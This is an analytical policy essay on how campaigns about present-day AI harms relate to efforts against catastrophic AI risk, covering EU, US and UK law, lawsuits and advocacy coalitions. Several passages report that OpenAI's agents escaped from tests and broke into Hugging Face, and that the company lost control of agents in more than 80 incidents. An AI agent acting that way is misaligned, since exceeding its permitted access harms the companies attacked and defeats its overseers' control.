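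It isn't clear that the Act covers what happened, partly because it mostly concerns products that companies put on the EU market, and the agents escaped from tests inside American companies. ‘AI must remain under human direction’ (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Its origins in product safety may be a handicap here, because an unreleased AI model can endanger the public, which an unsold car rarely does.

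Another weakness, according to an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. It also asks the Commission to be ready to evaluate models itself and, if necessary, remove them from the market. Removing a model could prevent harm, though the Commission has never used this power.

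The Act has also brought the two communities into regular contact. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who in 2019 co-wrote an article against dividing near-term from long-term concerns, chairs the panel of scientists that advises on these models. A deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, co-chairs the Act's advisory forum. In November 2026 the leaders of both bodies discussed how to work together. It is too early to know whether either body will learn anything it would otherwise have missed.

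### President Biden's order

President Biden addressed both present-day harms and larger risks in one executive order on 30 October 2023. The order told federal agencies to prevent discrimination by AI in housing, public benefits and criminal justice. It also required companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations to report their plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

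Perhaps the security rules would have survived if they had been in a separate order from the civil rights provisions. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The second complaint hardly applies to a requirement to report tests for weapons risks. In a roughly comparable case, Biden's last order on cybersecurity, signed four days before he left office, dealt with security throughout, and Trump amended it instead of revoking it.

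On the other hand, Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on many subjects that day. The complaint about innovation applied to the reporting rules too, and some Republicans had objected to their legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to supply the Korean War. An executive order is also easy to undo, since the next president can revoke it with a signature. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but had not finished it.

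After the revocation, the new administration separated the work on present-day harms from the work on catastrophic risk, which Biden had combined, and kept part of the latter. It kept the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and directed it towards risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A month later, its AI plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

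I think the order would have been revoked anyway. The combination probably made the reporting rules harder to save, but it did not end the testing of dangerous models, which had a dedicated agency and a rationale that Republicans accepted.

The order is also poor evidence that work on present-day harms builds capacity to address larger risks. Its civil rights provisions drew on earlier work, notably the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The reporting rules drew on the 1950 statute and on promises AI companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Some officials may have learned about AI while working on the Blueprint and used that knowledge later, but the power to demand test results didn't come from work on discrimination.

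### Britain's two institutions

Britain's AI Safety Institute focused on catastrophic risks from the start. It grew out of a taskforce on the most advanced models and opened in November 2023, at the time of the government's summit on AI risk. It also did some research on AI's effects on society. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

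The government dropped work on politically awkward present-day harms, such as bias, but kept work on harms that nobody defends, and it set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research, so its work on catastrophe did not depend on its work on bias.

The government created the institute to work on advanced models rather than present-day harms, so it fails the first test for transfer. Its creation shows that a state can build an agency for catastrophic risk directly, in less than a year. The institute lacks legal power, so it can test models only when companies let it, as its late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

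Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has power over online services largely because of campaigns to protect children. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing a great deal of material about suicide and self-harm on social media. Her father's campaign helped lead to the Online Safety Act of 2023, which lets Ofcom demand information from companies, order a report by an outside expert, and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act also requires companies to assess the risks to users before making a major change to a service.

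Parliament wrote the Act for social media and search engines, so it covered only some chatbots. This gap became embarrassing around the turn of 2026, when people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexual images of real women and children. The government then moved to bring AI chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content, and created a power to restrict children's access to whole categories of service.

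Some campaigners regard the Act as the model to follow. A single terrible case led to it, and ministers keep widening it, partly because few politicians want to vote against protecting children. So far it has grown only to cover other present-day harms, from self-harm videos to deepfakes and chatbots that befriend teenagers, and nobody has yet used it against a catastrophic risk.

Britain's Online Safety Act could be used against some larger risks. If a chatbot gave a terrorist instructions for a weapon, Ofcom might be able to act, because terrorism is among the offences that companies must guard against. But the Act covers what people encounter online, so it is of little use when a model escapes from a test, as in the break-in by OpenAI's agents, where no British user saw anything illegal on a chatbot.

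So in Britain the institute has the expertise and Ofcom has the legal power. Ofcom's experience of making foreign technology companies hand over documents and assess risks in advance would suit a regulator of advanced AI. If Parliament gave that job to Ofcom, or if the institute hired Ofcom's enforcement staff, child safety work would have helped to regulate advanced AI. But Parliament could also give the institute its own powers, modelled on financial or nuclear regulation, and then the Online Safety Act would have been unnecessary for this purpose.

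### Consumer law and runaway agents

American officials have used much older laws to investigate AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC's main power is to enforce a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, so in principle the agency can act before anyone is injured.

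The year before, the FTC had ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protected children who use chatbots as companions. This order of events fits the capacity claim, which predicts that an agency would learn about the companies through child safety and then move on to dangerous agents. But the FTC had its powers long before anyone worried about chatbots, and the summer's break-ins would have given it a reason to investigate anyway. To tell whether the earlier inquiry helped, we would need to know whether the same staff worked on both, or whether the later subpoenas reused the earlier questions.

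States have brought two different kinds of case, one of which concerns harm to users. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over such harm on 14 October 2026, after Florida brought a similar suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the complaints concern delusions, dangerous medical advice, suicide and violence, and allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. OpenAI replies that it has strong protections for young users.

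California's suit of 16 November against OpenAI is about the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the victim was a company and nobody was hurt. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers a whole community.

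In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that every major AI laboratory has faced the same problem and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta will have to prove the allegations, and a court may decide that an attack on one company did not endanger the public.

The central claim in both the California and October suits is that the company misled people about safety. Lawyers who learned to prove this about harm to teenagers could use the same methods in a case about runaway agents. But the suits came only a month apart, and Bonta's investigation was public before the October suits. The laws are also generations old, so any transfer here came mostly from a century of consumer protection, with little from work on AI bias or deepfakes.

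### Preventing a catastrophe or answering for it

The penalty could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California can seek $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the suit names two, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the total would be $400,000. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic implants, however, California judges counted Johnson & Johnson's communications with doctors and patients, and the penalty came to about $302 million after an appeal. If a court counted misled ChatGPT users in a similar way, the total could reach billions of dollars. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

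A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is no greater for an accident that would kill a million people than for one that would just bankrupt the company. If AI permanently escaped human control, there might not be any courts left to hear a lawsuit.

Court orders are more promising, because they can deal with dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. In a California public nuisance case, courts held that manufacturers of lead paint had to pay to find and remove it from old houses, including houses where no child had yet been poisoned. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, but the first complaint dated from 2000, and a danger from AI could spread during a case that long in a way that lead paint does not.

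The FTC has broad powers but acts slowly. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. This process can change a company's behaviour over a decade, but only if the early offences aren't catastrophic.

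Another drawback of deception claims is that they depend on what a company has promised. An attorney general can compare a laboratory's conduct with its detailed safety commitments, but has much less to go on if the laboratory has said nothing. Relying on these claims alone could therefore encourage companies to be vague. Disclosure rules, like those in the EU and in California's law on catastrophic risk, reduce that problem by making silence an offence.

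So far, these cases may have been most useful as a source of information. If California's account is right, its investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public knew about. Legislators, insurers and researchers can act on that kind of figure before anything worse happens, and a state that can issue subpoenas can get it without a company's cooperation.

California's ability to reduce the danger itself depends on the order it wins. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) traces the suit to a lack of safeguards, and the obvious remedy is to require them. A judge could make OpenAI isolate its tests properly, admit an outside monitor and tell the state about every escape. A settlement could impose the same terms well before any trial. Either would be close to regulation, but would apply to only one company.

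## What have joint campaigns over AI laws achieved?

People worried about present AI harms and people worried about AI catastrophe have several times wanted the same thing from a legislature. Their largest joint effort, against a federal ban on state AI laws, has succeeded so far. A few organisations have also worked on one concern and then the other, so we can check what they carried over from the first to the second.

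### Encode

Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at age 15. The Hindu reports that Encode's first aim was to defeat Proposition 25, a California ballot measure to replace cash bail with software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Revanur objected that similar software had shown racial bias. Voters rejected the measure that November. Bail bond companies had paid for most of the campaign against it, so a new youth group can't claim much of the credit.

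Encode is now best known for its work on laws for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Revanur explained the change in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Friends had tried without much success to persuade her that AI could be catastrophic. She thought the main danger was that AI worked badly and officials would trust it anyway. Then ChatGPT came out in her first year at college, and using language models every day convinced her that she had underestimated the technology.

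So work on bias didn't lead Revanur to worry about catastrophe. If anything, her belief that AI was overrated made catastrophe harder for her to take seriously. But when she changed her mind, she already had an organisation she could redirect.

Encode has since given up much of what it built in its early years. Its unpaid high school and college volunteers could get a lot of people to phone a member of Congress, but Revanur found it hard to turn those calls into political results. Encode became a small professional lobbying group. *Small Nonprofit Accuses OpenAI of Intimidation Tactics Over AI Safety Law* (fundsforNGOs, 2025) describes it as having three people.

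Encode's donors have changed too. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a hostile profile, names the Omidyar Network, set up by the founder of eBay, as the initial funder. Encode's *Donate* page now lists youth and technology funders alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both back work on extinction risk. The page gives no dates, so it's unclear whether the safety money came before or after the change of direction. Revanur dates the change of mind to the end of 2022. The new money probably does more to explain how Encode could afford to lobby on frontier models than why it wanted to.

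Encode does moderately well on the three tests for transfer. It existed more than three years before its first frontier bill, and Revanur used its name and her own experience in the campaign. It is doubtful that the campaign would have lacked anything without Encode, because the bill had other sponsors and safety donors could have hired other lobbyists. As a young campaigner with a record on racial bias, Revanur may have found it easier to talk to unions and civil rights groups than a new safety organisation would have, but establishing that would require testimony from those groups.

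### ControlAI

ControlAI was worried about catastrophe from the start, although it looks like a similar case. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group to October 2023, just before Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The group opposed AI companies' own policies on when to build more powerful models because it considered those policies too weak. It then campaigned to keep the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act.

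ControlAI turned to deepfakes only after that, from December 2023 to June 2024. According to its *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies backed its proposal for a ban that would cover every company in the supply chain. ControlAI also wrote draft bills for Britain and the United States, and led a coalition of organisations mostly from outside the field of AI risk. In March 2025 it began its current campaign, the Direct Institutional Plan, which asks legislators to support binding rules on superintelligence.

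The plan's originator acknowledges in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that ControlAI ran its early, short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise" and afterwards raised the money for a long one on extinction. The new funding adequately explains the timing of the move. This could still count as transfer if the deepfakes campaign showed donors that the group was competent. But two of the three early campaigns were about the most advanced models, and donors who cared about extinction might have funded work on it anyway.

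The contacts from the deepfakes campaign seem to have mattered less. According to the essay, ControlAI now gets politicians' attention through cold emails, which a group with enough useful contacts would hardly need. Britain also held a general election in July 2024, just after the campaign ended, and new members won about half the seats in the House of Commons. Some experience did carry over, since Andrea Miotti, who spoke for the campaign in the press, still leads the group according to ControlAI's *About Us*.

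By early 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported its campaign on superintelligence. The campaign gained roughly nine supporters a month, about the same rate as the one on deepfakes. The comparison is rough because staff and budgets may have differed, but it suggests that legislators didn't need to hear about deepfakes first to support a campaign on superintelligence.

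Signatures are also a weak measure of commitment. A critic who commented on the essay counted 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories. The critic then searched for statements by five of them. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or statements about deepfakes, sexual images made with Grok, or data centres and the climate. ControlAI's side pointed to two House of Lords debates in January 2026, on extinction risk and a possible moratorium on superintelligence.

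Anyone could test whether the first campaign helped the second by comparing their lists of supporters. Britain's parliaments and assemblies have about 1,700 members in total, so lists of 64 and 112 names drawn at random would share about four (64 × 112 / 1,700 ≈ 4.2). Some legislators support almost any campaign about technology, so the overlap would have to be well above four to suggest that the first campaign helped.

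Another reader accused ControlAI of exaggerating the harm from deepfakes and guessed that its real aim was to slow AI down. The essay's author denied that the campaign was misleading, but didn't use the essay to recommend more campaigns like it. Like Nate Soares, the author wants safety groups to tell lawmakers directly about extinction, and accuses many of them of using other subjects to avoid doing so.

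### Two bills in California

Encode had its first chance to combine the two concerns in 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors.

In California, organisations can co-sponsor a bill and help negotiate its text. Encode co-sponsored one with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and with Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on poverty and corporate power. The partners wanted different clauses. Economic Security California Action was particularly interested in a part of the bill that would create a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies.

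Encode also helped to bring in labour unions and Hollywood actors. The actors' union had gone on strike in 2023, partly over digital copies of performers, which SB 1047 did not address. The actors therefore used some of the public attention they had gained in a dispute over a present harm to support a bill about catastrophe, although they were already famous before the strike. On 17 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws protecting performers' likenesses, and twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047.

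Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Those ideas became the core of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and protects employees who report dangers, but it left out the earlier bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement. Revanur says Encode's negotiators kept an important provision that industry wanted to remove, a secure way for employees to warn the state about models that a company uses only internally.

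Revanur argues that SB 1047 made SB 53 possible because the first campaign built a coalition and a working relationship with Wiener's office, and drew enough attention to make the governor appoint the experts. The arrival of "reasoning models" is a rival explanation. The policy analyst Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, and Wiblin, who interviewed him, attributes this to the new models, whose abilities had impressed Ball. Revanur accepts that such models had made people in Sacramento more anxious. SB 53 was also much weaker than SB 1047, and so easier to sign.

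Both explanations are probably partly right. But even if Revanur is entirely right, SB 1047 was a bill about catastrophe, so advocates built this capacity by working on catastrophe directly. Although they lost, the capacity was still useful a year later.

Revanur thinks California's law made it easier to pass New York's RAISE Act and a bill in Illinois. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models (Bailey, 2026, *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*). Outside audits were one of the main requirements California had dropped.

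Work on child safety may have contributed to New York's RAISE Act. State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the act after sponsoring a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds for children. This sequence is consistent with the claim that work on present-day harms builds capacity for preventing catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the first law helped the second. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, had worked as a software engineer, and his interest in AI didn't depend on the child safety law.

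### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law is called pre-emption. The bill threatened state rules on deepfakes and discrimination as well as any future state law on catastrophic risk, so people who disagreed on most other AI questions shared a reason to oppose it.

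Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was central to the Senate fight. Musicians in Nashville worried about AI copies of their voices, and Tennessee had passed a law against such copies in 2024. Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children and performers, but only if those laws didn't burden AI too much. Common Sense Media (2025), a child safety group, rejected it on 30 June. Its founder, Jim Steyer, complained that the senators had written the text without the group's input and that it would undo states' progress in protecting children. Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

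The partners contributed different things. Child safety groups and artists gave Blackburn reasons to oppose a deal she had just made, and because they opposed it, its exemptions no longer protected the deal politically. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, which strengthened opposition within both parties. Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon made it easier for Republicans to vote against something the technology industry wanted.

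The safety groups mainly helped the others work together, if their own accounts are right. Encode says its co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, led successful efforts against pre-emption. Revanur says the partners would not all have found each other without organisers. She gives much of the credit to a colleague who runs monthly calls with hundreds of allies, and to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another advocacy group. Governors and attorneys general would have defended their own powers anyway, and Common Sense Media already had plenty of contacts in Washington. The organisers may still have improved the timing and the message, which could matter in a fight decided in one night.

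The margin makes the opposition look broader than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the compromise failed, so not all 99 senators supported state AI laws.

Defeating the ban mattered immediately for people worried about catastrophe, because the ban could have made SB 53 unenforceable. SB 53, which addressed catastrophic risk, was still in draft, and the standing that child safety groups had earned through years of work on present harms helped protect it. This is one of the better examples in AI policy of work on present harms helping efforts to prevent catastrophe. But the child safety groups had built that standing for their own reasons, and the groups focused on catastrophic risk benefited without having done any of that work.

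### Pre-emption since the vote

The same partners have had to fight pre-emption several more times. Its supporters tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill at the end of 2025. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains that the order set up a group of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration also asked Congress in March 2026 for a light national standard.

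In May 2026 Revanur said the supporters of pre-emption had offered nothing that would tempt any important partner to leave the coalition. Those supporters were also quarrelling among themselves. The next proposals came closer to tempting a partner away.

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it. At least one safety group also opposed it, telling Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

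The two sponsors spent seven weeks revising part of the draft, then introduced it as the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, which publishes statements from Congress, its main provisions would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, submit to outside audits, and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Public Knowledge, a consumer and digital rights group, and ARI might have opposed the draft together, but they differed over the act. Public Knowledge supported it, while ARI, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the pre-emption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

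The FRONTIER Act could divide the coalition further. As introduced, it would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California and Illinois. The bill would leave states free to protect children and to apply their general laws. A child safety group could therefore accept it and lose little, while an AI safety group would have to give up the state laws it had helped to pass in exchange for federal ones.

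On 19 November Trahan proposed floor pre-emption, under which states could keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. A House deal on children's online safety had used the same approach in June, according to The Washington Times (2026). Trahan sits on the committee that made that deal, so the idea may have come from there. But Congress has used federal floors for decades, including for the minimum wage, so someone would probably have suggested one anyway.

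The coalition has done less for the best-known state law on AI discrimination, since defending a state's right to make laws doesn't stop the state from weakening them. Colorado passed the law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, the legislature replaced it with a version that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed many safety and testing requirements.

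Blackburn's vote in July 2025 did not commit her to defending every state AI law. She has proposed a federal framework to protect children and creators that would pre-empt some state laws, though one lawyer quoted in IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* expects it to leave state rules on AI bias alone.

Congress has still not passed a general ban on state AI laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Trump will still be able to veto bills, however. The debate has moved from whether to have a federal standard to what states may add to it. If Congress sets a minimum standard, someone will have to decide whether a state law that is stricter in one way and laxer in another counts as "more protective".

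### The London march

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new group focused on existing harms, marched together past the offices of OpenAI and other companies in King's Cross, London. About 300 people came, according to PauseAI UK, in roughly equal numbers from each side. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer who took part, names a third organiser, Mad Youth Organise, and puts the crowd in the thousands. PauseAI UK's figure is more believable, because organisers seldom undercount their own protests.

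The protest was probably the largest up to then that was only about AI. PauseAI's half, about 150 people, was bigger than its earlier British protests, but that could be because more people were worried about AI by then.

Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, had found that most people in AI safety liked the idea of a broad protest but had misgivings about marching with a group that didn't stress extinction. Miller kept PauseAI's brand separate from Pull the Plug's, with its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing down frontier development. Pull the Plug wanted binding citizens' assemblies, in which a small group of the public hear from experts and then make decisions on AI.

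Supporters who discussed the plan online disagreed about both the alliance and the assemblies. Some feared that an alliance whose members saw the danger differently would backfire. One thought citizens' assemblies would be a disaster, given what much of the public believes about vaccines and nuclear power. Another replied that assembly members are paid to study a subject in depth and that, as far as the commenter knew, the results were usually reasonable.

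Separate branding avoided a fight over the message, but it also meant that the groups marched together without much of a shared demand. The marchers seem to have got on well. Afterwards people ate together and held their own assembly about their fears and hopes for AI, which is the only later joint activity on record. When PauseAI UK appealed for donations in the following months, it praised the march as coalition building but listed no second project with Pull the Plug. It was looking for partners for a law to make AI companies liable for harm, which would be an obvious next project for the two groups.

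### Humans First and the data centres

Some American organisers want a permanent alliance. Alex McCoy works for Humans First, a political advocacy group, building support on the left. He told Transformer that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that rich men in San Francisco talking about extinction will not. He argues that all these dangers have a common cause, which is that a few investors and executives have too much power. John Sherman, who runs GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction but, like McCoy, wants to start with whatever already concerns people, such as a new data centre behind a school.

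The results of these plans are still unclear. Humans First has also met the suspicion that such alliances attract. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article written to discredit the group, alleges that effective altruist donors funded the group to infiltrate the right. Conservatives who believe this will be harder to recruit, whether or not the allegation is true.

Training advanced AI requires data centres, so they look like the most promising common ground between local residents and people worried about superintelligence, though the two groups' practical interests overlap less than one might expect. Residents win if the developer moves a planned data centre to another county, but that does very little for people worried about superintelligence, because the computers will train the same models there. A national halt to construction, by contrast, could limit the total computing power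 available to AI companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders called for such a halt in December 2025. Two months later he met Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The order suggests that people worried about extinction found an ally in Sanders without having to persuade him to make a demand close to theirs. Congress has not adopted a halt.

The two sides also disagree about facts. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, gives the example of data centres' water use. Many local campaigners consider it a serious harm, while many people in AI safety think the figures are exaggerated. Nguyen expects a broad alliance to be overwhelmed by people who misunderstand the situation. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab is more hopeful. She points out that climate groups disagree about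 much but all want to limit warming, and suggests that AI groups meet regularly to look for a similar shared aim.

### From one demand to another

| Case | Partners | Shared demand | Result | Used again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode, from 2020 | Youth activists, later safety donors | Changed from stopping bail algorithms to regulating frontier models | Helped to pass SB 53 | The organisation and its founder's experience; much less of the volunteer network |
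| ControlAI, from 2023 | Deepfake campaigners, mostly from outside AI risk | A ban on deepfakes | 64 British legislators in support | Staff and perhaps donors' confidence; no clear use of the contacts |
| SB 1047 and SB 53 | Safety groups, an economic justice group, unions, actors | Rules for frontier models | Veto in 2024, weaker law in 2025 | Yes, from the first bill to the second |
| Pre-emption | Child safety groups, artists, state officials, populist conservatives, safety groups | No federal ban on state AI laws | 99–1 vote in 2025; no ban as of December 2026 | Yes, in later rounds of the same fight |
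| London march, 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug, Mad Youth Organise | Separate demands | About 300 marchers | An assembly afterwards; no later joint campaign on record |
| Humans First and data centres | Safety advocates, workers, parents, local residents | Limits on AI companies or on construction | No national halt | Too early to judge |

Partners have campaigned together for the same demand several times, but there is little evidence that they then campaign together for a different one. Encode is the clearest exception. Its allies against pre-emption now ask it to support their child safety bills, and its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, checks each bill for threats to free speech. Revanur says the allies have also learned to trust Encode. When they dislike a line in a bill, she says, they call to ask about it and often end up agreeing with Encode.

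Encode built this capacity in about a year. But the example mostly shows a group concerned about catastrophe helping with a present-day issue, not work on present-day harms helping to prevent catastrophe. Allies can also choose different partners for their next campaign. In January 2026 Common Sense Media joined OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, in supporting a California ballot measure on children and AI.

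Congress may soon provide a better test, if it takes up a bill that keeps state protections for children but overrides state laws on frontier models. Such a bill would give the child safety groups what they wanted. If they oppose it anyway because their partners would lose, the coalition will have produced a commitment between the groups that outlasts their common interest.

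## When does the present-day issue take over?

If the child safety groups accepted a bill that overrides state laws on frontier models, the AI safety groups that fought pre-emption alongside them would lose what they had joined for, even though nobody had broken a promise. This would be issue capture, in which a joint effort comes to serve one partner's issue, or an outside interest, and drops the aim another partner joined for. Unlike in spillout, the activists may all stay while the aim changes.

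A disappointed partner can call almost anything capture, including an ordinary compromise. A group that compromises gives up some of its demands to win the rest, and can say what it traded. The sponsors of California's SB 53 gave up outside audits and the shutdown requirement, but the law still addressed catastrophe.

A group may also have good reasons to change its aim. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded in 1938 to fight polio, turned to birth defects in 1958, once vaccination had made polio much rarer. To tell such a change from capture, one can ask whether the leaders can defend the new aim without mentioning their partners, and whether they would keep it if the partners' money or votes went away.

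### A stronger partner sets the demands

Those questions can be hard to answer even a century later. In 1916 the NAACP began a campaign against lynching, with mass demonstrations and a bill in Congress. It is now better known for its lawsuits over segregated schools, which ended in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. The Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, helped pay for the early stages of that work. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Francis argues that funders used their financial leverage to shift the NAACP's focus from racial violence to education, and calls this "movement capture". In Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Philanthropy Captures Social Movements*, Francis contrasts this account with the "celebratory story" of a foundation and a civil rights group joining forces.

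The NAACP may instead have changed its strategy for its own reasons. "Movement Capture or Movement Strategy?", an exchange between Francis and the legal historian John Fabian Witt, considers that possibility (announced in Legal History Blog, *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, 2020). Some facts favour this explanation. Senators had blocked the anti-lynching bill in 1922, and lynchings became less common over the following years. The NAACP's leader, James Weldon Johnson, sat on the fund's board, and the NAACP kept lobbying against lynching in the 1930s. But the leaders of a poor organisation can come to believe in whatever its donors will fund without noticing that the money changed their minds.

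In a coalition, a large membership can have the same effect as money. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", share out its economic gains and stop it from raising utility bills. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (2026) describes AI safety as "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Unions and environmental groups have more members and more lobbyists, so the clauses they want are more likely to survive a negotiation. The bill doesn't define "safe" or "effective", and it has no plan for an international treaty, which many supporters of a pause consider essential.

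This isn't capture yet, because the bill has almost no chance of passing and so nobody has had to trade anything away. The bill also includes export controls, which matter to people who fear that a ban would only move AI development abroad.

### A shared word loses its meaning

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, coined the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance held together by a word that its members understand differently. The idea came out of conversations that Critch describes in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Over about ten years, Critch asked roughly thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness", and pressed them to describe a process in their own minds. They gave 17 different answers, including being awake, feeling pleasure and pain, and sensing where one's limbs are. Nearly all of them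 valued what they meant by the word, and more than 80% seemed surprised by the others' answers.

Critch infers that an alliance to protect "consciousness" can grow because of confusion about what the word means. If someone insists on a definition, the alliance splits into smaller groups that each value something narrower. Members therefore resist clear definitions, on purpose or out of habit, and the alliances that resist them most last longest.

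The evidence for this is thin. Critch took few notes and reconstructed the answers from memory, and one reader who liked the concept still marked the essay down for its method. The conversations show that people mean different things by a word, but not that any real alliance depends on the difference. Critch lists "safety" as another possible case without arguing for it. In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch proposes telling allies openly that they mean different things by the word and that all the meanings deserve to be taken seriously.

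American politicians have stretched the word "existential" in this way. In London in November 2023, as Britain's AI summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Sanders talked at length about human extinction when he announced the data centre bill, but Ocasio-Cortez, according to Transformer, used "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

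Harris argued openly that such harms deserve the same weight as extinction, so nobody was deceived. But a politician can now promise to deal with existential threats from AI and mean electricity prices, and a voter worried about extinction can't tell from the slogan alone which is meant.

### One party adopts the cause

In 1998 about as many Republicans as Democrats told pollsters that the effects of global warming had already begun. In 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with only about two-fifths of Republicans.

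*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) warns that AI safety could go the same way. It imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 and posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Viewers would begin to doubt the asteroid warning. The essay accepts that AI safety has to engage in politics over computing power, liability and treaties. It objects to "hobby politics", such as public opinions on housing or the Middle East, because they put off people who might otherwise listen. It therefore recommends that organisations endorse nobody, except perhaps over AI itself, that people in public roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

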